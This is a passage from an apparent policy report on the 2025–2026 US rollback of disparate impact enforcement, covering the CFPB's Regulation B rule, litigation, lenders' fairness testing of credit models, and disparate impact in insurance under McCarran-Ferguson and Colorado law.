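Before *Loper Bright*, a court that found ECOA unclear would probably have accepted the Federal Reserve's 1977 effects test, and might then have accepted the CFPB's removal of it in 2026. Now neither regulation settles what the act means. *Loper Bright* still allows defenders of the test to argue that judges should respect an interpretation that an agency adopted soon after a law passed and then held for decades. The CFPB replies that the interpretation rested entirely on committee reports, so its age adds little to its reasoning.

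One industry commenter supported removing the effects test but asked the CFPB not to replace it, arguing that courts should decide whether a statute allows a particular claim. HUD took roughly that approach in its housing proposal. The CFPB instead added a sentence stating that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. That sentence could matter in private lawsuits, because the act protects a lender that follows an official CFPB rule or interpretation in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down. A lender accused of causing a disparate impact after July 2026 can therefore argue that it was following the regulation. This defence would have been much weaker if the CFPB had only deleted the test.

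*Loper Bright* also affects how easily a later administration could undo the rule. A future CFPB could restore the old wording within months, but the wording would have no legal force if the Supreme Court had by then held that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. A ruling that ECOA also covers unintentional discrimination would equally bind opponents of the effects test.

### What the credit rule left standing

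Disparate treatment is still unlawful, whether it is open or works through a proxy. The new commentary on Regulation B covers neutral criteria that function as proxies if a lender has "designed or applied" them to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. Industry commenters wanted the CFPB to add that statistical imbalances alone cannot prove disparate treatment, but the agency declined and left the question to judges. A private plaintiff may therefore still build a case on statistics, although the CFPB's own staff may not rely on them alone.

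ECOA itself is unchanged. Applicants who believe a lender has violated it can still sue and argue that the statute covers discriminatory effects, though the regulation no longer supports that argument. State attorneys general can also enforce ECOA and Regulation B, and they told the CFPB that narrowing the regulation would narrow their powers.

The loss is greatest for loans that the Fair Housing Act does not cover. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's final rule recalibrates fair lending enforcement* (2026) lists credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small-business credit.

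The rule also narrowed Regulation B's long-standing ban on discouraging applications on a prohibited basis, which regulators had relied on in many cases of redlining, the avoidance of minority neighbourhoods. The ban now covers only words and images, so a lender's choice of where to open branches or advertise no longer counts as discouragement. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can make credit available to groups that would otherwise have trouble getting it. According to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*, the agency then withdrew a 2020 advisory on how to set up such programmes.

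### The lawsuits against the rule

Four organisations sued the CFPB over the rule in the federal district court for the District of Columbia on 27 May 2026. Two are non-profit groups, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), the other two are businesses, BLDS, which provides statistical analysis to banks and government agencies, and SolasAI, which develops software. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they argue the rule is arbitrary, contrary to ECOA and beyond the CFPB's authority, and that the agency did not follow the required procedures. They also argue that the rule is invalid because of the way the CFPB's acting director was appointed.

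The plaintiffs must first show that the rule harms them. Mayer Brown (2026) expects the non-profit groups to find this difficult, because they must prove that the rule interferes with their core activities and drains their resources. A court dismissed the National Fair Housing Alliance's 2018 case against HUD on this ground. A company that loses customers because lenders no longer need disparate impact testing has a more ordinary financial injury, which is probably one reason the plaintiffs include BLDS and SolasAI.

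The plaintiffs did not ask Judge Beryl Howell to block the rule while the case proceeds, so it took effect on schedule. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second suit, which the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations filed in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. It challenges all three parts of the rule. The CFPB discussed ECOA decisions from four appeals courts, and the court that hears appeals from Massachusetts is not one of them. By early December neither court had ruled on whether the rule is lawful.

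If the plaintiffs win only because the CFPB explained its decision badly or rushed the process, the agency can try again with better procedure. But if the judge holds that ECOA requires the effects test, the agency cannot remove the test by rule.

Supporters of the effects test could end up worse off than before they sued if they lose on the second question. An appeals court that reads ECOA as covering only intentional discrimination would bar private disparate impact claims under the act throughout its circuit, and the Supreme Court could do so nationally. Consumer Finance Monitor says that the case will probably reach the Supreme Court, that the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB, and that the administration may want such a ruling. But any private disparate impact suit under ECOA could have brought the question to the Court anyway.

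### Attempts to end old settlements

The government has had more trouble undoing agreements that judges supervise. The CFPB had accused Townstone Financial, a small mortgage company, of discouraging Black applicants through remarks on its radio programme. In 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's power to ban such discouragement, and Townstone later settled for $105,000. Under new leadership, the CFPB joined the company in asking the trial judge to cancel the settlement. The judge refused in June 2025, citing the importance of final judgments.

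The judgment stood, but the CFPB amended the rule behind it in 2026. The amendments give examples of statements that are not unlawful discouragement, such as support for local police or advice to look up a neighbourhood's crime statistics. Some commenters complained that the changes would permit remarks much like Townstone's.

The government also lost a larger case, in which it asked a court to end a redlining settlement that Lakeland Bank had signed under the Biden administration (Martinez, 2026, *Feds lose bid to terminate Lakeland Bank's Biden-era redlining deal*). Opponents argued that Provident Bank, which had bought Lakeland in 2024, had yet to pay out millions of dollars from a mortgage subsidy fund. Judges may still approve other requests, which are easier to grant when the lender has already done everything it promised. But in both cases the government needed a judge's permission,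 which it had not needed to rewrite an examination manual.

### Lending data

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to collect data on credit applications from small businesses, including those owned by women and minorities. The CFPB did not issue a full rule until 2023, and lawsuits and postponements then delayed it. The agency's revision of 1 May 2026, which took effect on 30 June, changed the compliance date again. It also changed the definition of a small business and the kinds of credit covered, according to Congress.wiki. The November 2025 proposal for this revision would have exempted lenders making fewer than 1,000 such loans a year, up from 100. It would also have removed loan prices and reasons for denial from the required data, both of which an outside researcher would want when looking for unequal treatment.

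KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) groups the revision with the disparate impact rule and finds that both carry out the president's directives on fair lending. The revision therefore looks less like a routine update, though the government may have wanted both simpler reporting and less fair lending enforcement. KPMG also expects little immediate change in lenders' obligations, because earlier delays had kept the 2023 requirements from applying.

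Mortgage data have a firmer legal basis because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act itself requires lenders to report applicants' race. The CFPB can exempt more small lenders or drop items that it added by regulation, but only Congress can remove the race requirement. A federal disparate impact claim therefore remains available in mortgage lending, as do public data to support it. Car loans and credit cards no longer have an explicit federal basis for such a claim, and comparable public data never existed for them.

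### How long each layer took to fall

The table measures each change from the executive order of 23 April 2025.

| Layer | Change | Date | Time from the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement priorities | CFPB memo on statistics and intent | 16 April 2025 | One week before |
| Examination practice | OCC removes disparate impact from its handbook | July 2025 | Under three months |
| Regulation, without public comment | Justice Department amends its Title VI rules | December 2025 | Over seven months |
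| Regulation, with public comment | HUD proposes to delete its housing rule | January 2026 | Nearly nine months, to the proposal |
| Regulation, with public comment | Amended Regulation B takes effect | 21 July 2026 | Fifteen months |
| Settlements under a judge | Judges refuse to end Townstone's and Lakeland's | June 2025; by August 2026 | Both survived |
| Statute | No amendment to ECOA's ban or the Fair Housing Act's | None | Not applicable |

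Changes that required fewer outsiders generally came first. A memo needed no one outside the agency, a rule with public comment needed at least a notice and a wait, and a settlement needed a judge. Legal procedure explains only part of the fifteen months that Regulation B lasted, because nearly seven of them passed before the CFPB published its proposal. The comment period, the agency's review and the 90-day wait before the rule took effect account for the other eight or so.

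The regulation had also lost much of its practical force long before July 2026. A borrower's lawyer could still cite the effects test in court throughout those fifteen months, but Venable notes that the CFPB had switched to looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

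## What made lenders test their models, and do they go on once examiners stop asking?

Lenders run most fair lending tests themselves, with their own data and staff, so they can keep testing after the rule that prompted the tests is gone. Whether they do depends on why they were testing. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 people who build, test, defend or inspect lending models, and is the first empirical account of how this work happens inside firms.

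The participants were 11 engineers, ten people from third parties such as vendors, seven lawyers and seven regulators, counted by main role. Four had worked in two of these roles. The researchers approached more than 100 practitioners through their own professional networks and referrals. Each interview lasted up to an hour, and the researchers promised to conceal participants' names and employers.

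People who know fairness researchers and agree to talk to them are probably more committed to this work than most. The sample included no one from a smaller financial institution or a state regulator, and participants may have made their firms sound better than they were. Three of the six researchers work for advocacy groups, and the paper is openly sympathetic to civil rights enforcement. But much of what the paper reports is unflattering to fair lending programmes, which makes it easier to believe. The interviews took place before the CFPB finished its 2026 rule, so they don't cover what has happened to lenders' programmes since.

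### How lenders test a model

Every participant who worked at a lender subject to fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending team. These teams usually start by rating a model's risk. A model that approves loans or sets prices gets a full review, while one with less influence on customers gets a lighter one.

Reviewers next check the model's variables, mainly for disparate treatment. They look for protected characteristics and obvious proxies, and ask whether each variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. They also test whether any variable correlates strongly with race or another protected characteristic. One former regulator had seen lenders sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. Green variables have a clear connection to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones may not go into a model.

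The riskiest models then go through a disparate impact test. Lenders use the adverse impact ratio and several other measures. One is the standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of the scores. If group A averages 700, group B averages 670 and the standard deviation is 60, the result is 0.5. Unlike the adverse impact ratio, this figure does not depend on the lender's approval cut-off.

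Some lenders used much more forgiving standards. One lawyer's bank compared the default rates a model predicted for each group with the group's past rates, and rated the model low risk if the predicted gap between groups was no wider than the past gap. The hypothetical lender with a ratio of 0.75 could easily pass that test. Another lawyer's firm often did no statistical testing of models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them. Firms mostly tested for race and sex, although the law covers other characteristics. One engineer thought this was because regulators seemed satisfied.

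Regulators had never prescribed a metric or a threshold. Lenders converged where the CFPB had published a method, such as its 2014 paper on estimating race from names and addresses. Otherwise, practice varied so much that one engineer who had also worked as a regulator doubted having seen any two institutions test in exactly the same way.

### The search for a less discriminatory alternative

If a test shows a disparity, many lenders look for a less discriminatory alternative. Most participants said their firms relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which the lender removes one variable, retrains the model, and checks whether the disparity has shrunk without much loss of accuracy. It then restores that variable and removes the next. A model with 40 variables gives 40 alternatives, and removing variables in pairs would give another 780.

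Drop-one analysis can work for a small model whose variables carry separate information. In a large machine-learning model, removing one variable often changes little because the others contain much of the same information. Several participants thought the method was no longer adequate.

A few described much larger searches, in which a firm trains thousands of candidate models with different variables and settings, then picks the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1 or 2 per cent of the original. Some firms used data on race and sex only to compare trained models, which their lawyers found easier to approve than using the data in training.

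The result depends heavily on how much performance a firm will give up. One participant gave the example of a model that scored 0.50 on the KS statistic, which measures how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. The alternatives scored 0.49, 0.48 and 0.40. A tolerance of 2 per cent would allow the first, and a tolerance of 5 per cent would also allow the second, but some modellers would reject all three. The participant found this strictness inconsistent, because firms may let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent over time before retraining it.

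Fair lending teams can generally only advise using the fairer model. An executive may decide that it costs too much and accept the legal risk of keeping the original.

Many lenders also separate the people who build models from the people who test them. Only the testers can see data on race, so that builders cannot put it into a model and expose the lender to a disparate treatment claim. The separation makes problems hard to fix. One engineer explained that builders were told to change a model but could not see the analysis showing what was wrong with it. Another left a job partly over this arrangement.

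Some firms have relaxed the separation. One gives builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. It limits how often they can use the tool, because with 150 runs a builder could in effect work out the hidden data by trial and error.

### Examinations and lawsuits

Black and colleagues' main causal finding is that routine examinations did more than private lawsuits to make lenders test their models. One institution's lawyer said it searched for alternatives more to avoid "an unpleasant fair lending exam" than because of litigation. This makes sense because an examiner can ask for the lender's analysis without a complaint, while a rejected applicant cannot see the model or other people's files and may never suspect discrimination.

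This is evidence about what people believed their motives were. The most explicit statements come from that one lawyer, and the researchers had no comparison group of lenders who faced lawsuits but not examinations. Employers offer a rough comparison. They face private lawsuits and an agency that mostly waits for complaints, and routine testing seems much less common among them. But lenders have also long used and checked statistical models, which could explain part of the difference.

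Lenders also took examinations seriously partly because enforcement could follow. One lawyer's fair lending team cited each new government settlement when it asked colleagues to raise their standards. The finding seems fairly credible because participants in different roles gave similar accounts and it fits lenders' incentives.

Lenders that tested their models out of fear of examiners did not always test them well. Much of the work went into documents for regulators, such as a memo listing a model's variables, the test results, and the firm's reasons for rejecting any alternatives. One participant saw a large difference between firms that want to find a better model and firms that want to show they have looked for one. The study did not measure how much testing reduced disparities, so we cannot tell from it how much borrowers would lose if lenders stopped.

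Black and colleagues warn that supervision depends on officials' discretion, which can change with each administration. Their example is the April 2025 memo in which the CFPB essentially ended its reviews of disparate impact before any rule changed. *Trump administration shelved 'redlining' investigations into Bank of America and other lenders* (Mashayekhi, 2020) relayed a report that the OCC had closed at least six redlining investigations during President Trump's first term, despite its staff's recommendations.

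Besides closing individual cases, the OCC's July 2025 instructions barred examiners from following up on disparate impact risks, according to Winston & Strawn's *From Oversight to Omission* (2025). The credit union regulator made similar changes that September, according to Temenos' *Why Disparate Impact Still Matters for Financial Institutions*. Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims.

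If lenders tested mainly because of examinations, many have lost their main reason to test. The effect could take a while to appear. Lori Sommerfield, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *Bank Regulator Stops Hunting for Unintentional Bias Under Trump*, said in July 2025 that agencies schedule fair lending examinations up to a year ahead.

### Reasons to keep testing

The 2026 credit rule affected some tests more than others. Lenders still need to review their variables because, as Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes, proxies for race remain unlawful. Mortgage lenders also still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. For car loans and credit cards, the remaining legal reasons to test for disparate impact are state law and the chance that courts will reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

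The law firm Venable told lenders in May 2026 not to scrap their disparate impact testing immediately. Consumer Finance Monitor expects much of the legal risk to move to the states. California's legislature has since passed a bill to strengthen enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*).

Lenders also have reason to keep testing because ECOA allows five years to sue, longer than a presidential term. An applicant rejected in June 2026 could sue until June 2031, more than two years after the next president takes office. In American Banker's *Banks slow to follow Trump's lead on disparate impact*, the defence lawyer Chris Willis said a lender probably could not excuse a policy by saying that the government opposed the disparate-impact doctrine at the time.

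Willis was speaking soon after the April 2025 executive order. The argument has since weakened because the amended regulation gives lenders a good-faith defence under ECOA, though that defence does not cover decisions made before 21 July 2026 or claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law.

Changing course also costs money. Willis said businesses do not want to loosen their lending policies if they may have to tighten them again in four years. Likewise, a lender that cut its testing staff and software would have to replace them if a later administration revived the effects test.

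Testing may also improve the models. A variable review can catch inputs that have no sensible connection to repayment, and a fairer model may find good borrowers whom the old one missed. Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions would earn $2 billion more in revenue a year if Black customers had the same access to their products as other customers. But the estimate doesn't measure profit or show how much testing would contribute. If the commercial case were strong, lenders would not have needed examiners to make them test. The lawyer who worried about unpleasant examinations said the institution would not even do its disparate impact review without the legal risk.

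### Reasons to stop, and the privilege for self-tests

Dropping the tests saves money, but nobody has a good estimate of how much. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, records that the CFPB expected its rule to reduce monitoring, training and litigation, but the agency said it lacked the data to quantify the savings.

A test report can also become evidence against the lender that wrote it. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing when the law doesn't require it could add to a firm's legal risk. Congress tried to address this in 1996 by creating a legal privilege for self-tests under both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act. The privilege stops regulators and private plaintiffs from using the results against a lender that meets certain conditions.

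The privilege does not cover most of the testing described here. The Federal Reserve (1997) defined a self-test as one that creates information the lender could not get from its loan or application files. Sending Black and white testers to ask a bank about the same mortgage, and recording how staff treat them, qualifies. An adverse impact ratio does not, because it comes from existing applications, and it probably still does not qualify if the lender estimates race from the names and addresses in them. BankersOnline calls the definition very narrow and confirms that it excludes the analysis of existing loan files.

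Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the privilege also applies only to voluntary tests, so data collection that a government requires does not count. The lender must take corrective action if the results show that a violation is more likely than not, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15*. Results that show no violation are privileged too. A lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses the results or cites them in its own defence.

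The 2026 rule may have narrowed the privilege further. A self-test has to measure compliance with ECOA or Regulation B, and the CFPB now says that neither covers disparate impact. A test for disparate impact alone arguably no longer qualifies under ECOA, though the separate privilege for housing could still apply to mortgages.

Many lenders instead have their lawyers commission the analysis so that they can claim attorney-client privilege. Privilege can protect the lawyers' advice and the work behind it, but a plaintiff can still obtain the underlying loan files. Privilege also makes a good search harder to use in court, because a lender that cites the search as a defence may have to reveal the rest of the analysis.

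Acting on a test's results has also become riskier. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Signals Narrower Fair Housing Act Enforcement Focus* (2026) quotes the head of HUD's fair housing office as saying that it would no longer pursue "phantom discrimination based upon statistical disparities". The same office is scrutinising lending programmes that favour particular racial groups. In March 2026, HUD began investigating a Washington State programme whose applicants needed a parent or grandparent from certain racial or ethnic backgrounds (Orrick, 2026).

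A lender that chooses the fairer of two neutral models would have a much better defence than one that sets a racial condition for a loan. But a cautious lender may not want to find out how far the Office of Legal Counsel's argument against racially motivated changes extends beyond employment law.

A test report can count against a lender whether the lender ignores a disparity or corrects it, which gives some lenders a reason not to test. Avoiding the test protects car lenders better than mortgage lenders, because outsiders can calculate mortgage approval rates by race from public data.

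### What lenders have done since 2025

Most of the public evidence consists of predictions and advice. In the American Banker article, Jesse Van Tol, who leads the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, expected banks and well-known mortgage companies to keep considering disparate impact because federal policy had swung back and forth so often. He thought smaller and newer firms were more likely to take advantage of weaker enforcement. In *The State of Fair Lending*, written that June, the compliance trainer Moyer (2025) doubted that lenders could ever fully eliminate disparate impact risk.

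Companies that sell compliance products have said similar things. Asurity's *CFPB Signals a Major Shift in Fair Lending Standards Under Regulation B* warns institutions not to treat the rule as a broad reduction in their obligations, and Temenos argues that disparate impact still matters. These companies may well be right about the law, but they would lose business if lenders stopped testing.

The largest banks have become less willing to defend the doctrine publicly. In 2020 Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo all urged HUD to withdraw its plan to weaken the housing rule, although smaller banks disagreed, according to American Banker's *Big banks urge HUD to shelve redlining plan*. By January 2026, big banks had gone quiet about the CFPB's proposal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Silent on Trump Plan to Weaken Racism-in-Lending Rules* (2026), and industry lobbying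 groups supported it (McCorvey and Flitter, 2026). Because a bank can keep testing its models without saying so publicly, this is better evidence about the banks' politics than about whether they still test.

There is a little evidence that practice has changed. In May, Compliance Alliance announced in *C/A Tools Updated to Reflect Regulation B Final Rule Amendments* (2026) that it had revised its template fair lending policy, its risk assessment and its training on examinations. Banks that use these templates therefore had new paperwork almost two months before the rule took effect. The announcement does not show whether any of these banks changed their tests.

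The clearest example of lenders retreating involves special purpose credit programmes, which they had used to reach groups with poor access to credit. On 25 August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew their 2022 statement encouraging such programmes (NCUA, *HUD Leads Interagency Rescission of 2022 Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs*, 2026). Place's *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (2026) reports that some banks had already ended theirs because they saw the government's action coming. This shows that banks will drop a fair lending practice before anyone orders them to. It is weaker evidence that they will stop testing their models, because these programmes can use race openly and are easy for the government to find, whereas a model test is confidential.

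There appear to be no public figures on how many lenders have kept, reduced or abandoned disparate impact testing, or on how many fair lending staff they still employ. Lenders do not normally publish this work, and examinations are confidential. The OCC may not know either, because its examiners have stopped requesting the analyses.

Judging by their incentives, large mortgage lenders are the most likely to continue testing, and smaller companies that make car or personal loans are the most likely to stop. Lenders will probably cut back the search for alternatives before the basic test, because the search costs more, carries more of the new legal risk, and it was examiners who expected to see it documented. A lender could then truthfully say that it still tests its models while no longer doing much about the results.

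Better evidence may come from the lawsuit that BLDS and SolasAI joined against the credit rule. To show that the rule has harmed them, the companies may have to produce records of clients who cancelled or reduced their testing.

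## What happened in insurance, where the states hold most of the power?

The CFPB's credit rule does not apply to insurance. States license insurers and regulate their prices, so there is less federal regulation to remove when policy in Washington changes. HUD spent more than ten years in court defending its power to hold home insurers liable for disparate impact, and the courts had not settled the question when the federal government reversed its position. Colorado passed its own law on algorithms in insurance in 2021. The law is still in force and now covers more insurers than it did before the federal reversal, but the state has never adopted the test that was supposed to go with it.

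### The McCarran-Ferguson Act

In 1944 the Supreme Court held that Congress could regulate insurance as interstate commerce, which threatened the states' near-exclusive control of the industry. Congress responded within a year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Federal law normally overrides conflicting state law, but under this act a general federal law gives way to state insurance law, an arrangement lawyers call reverse pre-emption.

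Judge St. Eve (2014), in *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Donovan et al*, described the test that courts use. State law prevails if three conditions hold:

1. The federal law does not specifically relate to insurance.
2. The state enacted its own law to regulate insurance.
3. Applying the federal law would "invalidate, impair, or supersede" the state law.

The Fair Housing Act is a general housing law, and state rules on premiums plainly regulate insurance, so most disputes are about the third condition. The Supreme Court interpreted that condition in *Humana Inc. v. Forsyth* (1999), holding that a federal law may apply to insurers if it does not directly conflict with state regulation, frustrate a declared state policy or interfere with the way the state administers its rules. A federal ban that merely duplicates a state's ban can therefore apply to insurers.

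A case about credit scores shows how much depends on the state. A Black homeowner in Texas sued Farmers, claiming that the credit factors behind its prices had a disparate impact on minorities. The federal appeals court for the western states allowed such claims in principle but asked the Texas Supreme Court whether Texas law permitted the practice. That court answered in 2011 that Texas allows race-neutral credit scoring even if the effects differ by race. The federal claim could not proceed because it would have frustrated the state's policy. In a state that bans unjustified disparities, the same claim might have survived.

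The federal appeals court in Chicago went further in *Doe v. Mutual of Omaha* (1999), a disability case. It held that federal judges would interfere with state regulation merely by deciding whether an insurer's coverage limits were actuarially sound, even if federal and state law used the same standard. The court wrote that states "are not indifferent to who enforces their laws".

### What makes a premium fair

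Insurers consider a premium fair if it matches the cost they expect the customer to cause, an idea usually called actuarial fairness. State laws largely adopt this idea by banning "unfair discrimination", which in insurance law traditionally means charging different prices for the same risk. Judge Pallmeyer noted in the later ruling in the same case, *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Donovan et al* (2024), that every state permits insurers to price by risk and many require it.

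Suppose houses with modern wiring have a 1 per cent chance each year of a fire costing $100,000, and houses with old wiring have a 1.6 per cent chance. The expected costs are $1,000 and $1,600. If the insurer adds $200 for expenses, the premiums are $1,200 and $1,800. Now suppose that 80 of every 100 homeowners in group A have modern wiring, but only 40 of every 100 in group B do. The average premiums are:

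- Group A: (80 × $1,200 + 20 × $1,800) ÷ 100 = $1,320
- Group B: (40 × $1,200 + 60 × $1,800) ÷ 100 = $1,560

Group B pays 18 per cent more on average, although the insurer ignores group membership and charges everyone according to risk. An actuary would call these premiums fair, but a complainant would call the gap a disparate impact and ask the insurer to justify it.

If the groups are the same size, charging everyone $1,440 would close the gap. But owners with modern wiring would then pay $240 more than their risk warrants, and some would leave for a cheaper insurer. The average cost of insuring the remaining customers would rise, pushing the premium towards $1,800. Insurers call this adverse selection. The Chicago appeals court relied on it in 1992 when it wrote that "risk discrimination is not race discrimination" and questioned whether disparate impact could apply to insurers at all.

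The doctrine does not require a single price, because the insurer could defend the wiring rule at the second step by showing that old wiring causes fires. The two ideas of fairness can even favour the same change. An insurer might assume, without checking, that every old house has old wiring. If 20 of the 60 group B owners with old houses have rewired them, those 20 pay $1,800 for a $1,200 risk. Checking the wiring would reduce group B's average to $1,440 and halve the gap. The actuary and the complainant would then disagree only about the remaining $120. Real cases are harder, partly because inspections cost money and because a credit score may predict claims for reasons nobody is sure of.

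### The redlining cases of the 1990s

Mortgage lenders require borrowers to insure the house, so an insurer that avoids a neighbourhood can keep people from buying there. In *NAACP v. American Family* (1992), the appeals court in Chicago reasoned "No insurance, no loan; no loan, no house" and allowed Black residents of Milwaukee to sue the insurer under the Fair Housing Act for refusing coverage or charging more because of race. The company settled in 1995 for $14.5 million. The appeals court in Cincinnati agreed in 1995 that the act covers insurers, but the one in Richmond had held in 1984 that it does not.

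The Chicago and Cincinnati decisions concerned intentional discrimination and left open the question of disparate impact. Other cases came closer to that question by contesting insurers' written rules. In Toledo, a fair housing group challenged Nationwide's restrictions on insuring older and cheaper houses, which were more common in Black neighbourhoods. An Ohio court found in 1997 that a disparate impact claim would complement the state's insurance law.

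In the same decade, HUD tried and failed to write a detailed regulation on insurance. Pallmeyer's ruling quotes an appeals court that observed in 2008 that HUD had never applied a disparate impact analysis to an insurer. Home insurers therefore had no equivalent of the bank examiners whose visits made lenders test their models.

### More than ten years of litigation

HUD's 2013 disparate impact rule covered insurers. The agency explained why in half a page, saying that insurers could justify their practices case by case and that courts could deal with any conflict with state law as it arose.

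Two sets of insurance trade groups sued. In Washington, one set argued that the Fair Housing Act did not allow disparate impact claims against anyone. A judge agreed in 2014, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument the next year in *Inclusive Communities*. The Property Casualty Insurers Association of America's suit in Chicago was specific to insurance and remained a serious challenge for longer.

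In September 2014, St. Eve ruled partly for each side. She declined to decide whether the McCarran-Ferguson Act blocked the rule, because the answer depends on the particular insurance practice and state law. But she found that HUD had not considered how often state law would block these claims or explained why courts should work through cases that complainants could not win. She sent the matter back to HUD for a better explanation.

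HUD took two years to reply. Changes of administration then stalled the case until 2023, when the agency reinstated its rule and included seventeen pages on insurance. The judge in Washington ruled for HUD that September, and Pallmeyer did the same in March 2024.

Pallmeyer ruled only on whether HUD had explained itself reasonably, not on whether any insurer's prices were unlawful. HUD had argued that judges would not always need to second-guess actuaries, for example when an insurer had two equally sound ways of pricing and chose the one with the larger disparity. Pallmeyer found this "logically appealing" but could not predict how often such cases would arise. She also accepted that *Mutual of Omaha* prevents judges in her region from reviewing at least some risk-based pricing.

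The states disagreed about the rule. Attorneys general from fourteen states and the District of Columbia supported HUD, while insurance commissioners from Idaho, Montana, Louisiana and Oklahoma said the rule would disrupt their regulation. Pallmeyer treated this disagreement as a reason not to exempt insurers everywhere, since a national exemption would have taken the federal claim away from states that wanted it, while any state that objected could say so in its own law.

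Neither side produced much evidence about what the rule had done. The insurers relied on statements from 2014 predicting more lawsuits and higher costs, and ten years later they had nothing newer. Pallmeyer called this disappointing. The rule may have burdened insurers less than they had feared, but the lack of evidence also gives no reason to think that it made them change their prices.

Both trade groups appealed. The bankers' association backed the insurers by joining a brief that asked the appeals court in Chicago to strike down the rule, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files coalition amicus brief* (2024). Some judges were sceptical of the challenge. One judge in Washington called the insurers' argument "bogus" in November 2024, according to Law360's *National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies v. HUD, et al*. In Chicago the following January, a judge said the challenge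 would take "a 50-state survey to adjudicate", according to Bott (2025) in *7th Circ. Mulls Preemption Of HUD's Disparate-Impact Rule*.

Neither court had ruled when President Trump returned to office. On 31 January 2025, HUD asked the Washington court to pause its appeal because the new leadership would probably reconsider the rule, and the insurers did not object (Simpson Thacher, 2025). In December, HUD was still telling the court that its draft was under review. ArentFox Schiff's *Trump Administration Likely to Shield Property Insurers From ‘Disparate Impact’ Liability* predicts that the court will dismiss the appeal once a new rule replaces the old one. In the summer of 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that supported the insurers, still listed both cases as pending on its pages *National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies v. HUD* (2024) and *Property Casualty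 Insurers Association of America v. Todman* (2024).

If the appeals end that way, no appeals court will have decided whether the rule can apply to risk-based pricing. HUD's plan to delete the rule would leave mortgage lenders with a fairly developed body of court decisions. But insurers would return to the disagreement HUD wrote the rule to resolve, where the outcome depends on the region and each state's insurance code.

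Private claims are probably strongest where an insurer is not pricing risk. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners in Illinois allege that the company's automated claims screening subjects them to more scrutiny and delay. A judge allowed the disparate impact claim to proceed in 2023, even under *Mutual of Omaha*, because nothing yet suggested that the case would depend on whether a policy was actuarially sound.

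### Colorado's law and the test it was meant to have

Colorado's SB 21-169, which is older than and separate from the state's general AI law, covers insurers' use of algorithms and of what it calls external consumer data and information sources. These include credit scores, purchasing habits, education and social media activity. Its definition of unfair discrimination combines the two ideas of fairness. Using such data or a model based on them is unfair if three things are true:

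1. The data or model correlates with race or another protected characteristic.
2. Its use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group.
3. The negative outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and costs.

In the wiring example, group B's premiums meet the second condition, but they don't meet the third as long as the difference in premiums matches the extra cost of fires. If the insurer charged by age of house, and overcharged owners who had rewired, the premiums could meet the third condition too. An insurer with a disparity can therefore defend itself with loss data, if it has them.

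Colorado's law does not rely on the Fair Housing Act or on anything HUD has written. The McCarran-Ferguson Act, which the insurers used against HUD, would help Colorado, because under it a general federal statute does not normally displace a state's insurance law. It would not protect the state from a claim that its law violates the Constitution.

Colorado's Division of Insurance wrote one regulation on how insurers should govern their models and planned another on how they should test them. The first took effect for life insurers in November 2023. In August 2025, four months after the federal executive order against disparate impact, the Division extended it to health plans and insurers of private cars (Debevoise, *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers*, 2025). It does not cover home insurers, the subject of the federal litigation.

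The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* requires each covered insurer's board or a board committee to oversee the use of external data and models. A group drawn from departments such as legal, actuarial and data science must manage that use. The insurer must keep a current inventory of every model and data source, with its purpose and versions, and explain any material change. It must also monitor models for drift and document how it selects vendors, and it remains responsible for what they supply. In health insurance, when a model informs a decision to deny or modify a request for care, a medical provider must be ultimately responsible for that decision.

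Each insurer files an annual report of no more than ten pages, and an officer signs it to attest that the company complies. A company that cannot attest must submit a plan to correct the problem. The state can fine insurers for violations or suspend their licences. Confidentiality provisions cover the reports.

Item 11 in the regulation's list of requirements links the regulation to the missing half by requiring a description of the tests that the insurer has run "pursuant to requirements established by the Division", including the method, assumptions, results and any steps taken to correct unfair outcomes.

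The Division released a draft of those requirements for life insurers on 28 September 2023, according to Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025). Life insurers do not usually ask about race, so the draft told them to estimate it. The method, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding, adds first names to the surnames and addresses in the CFPB's proxy method. An insurer would then compare Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with white applicants in three steps:

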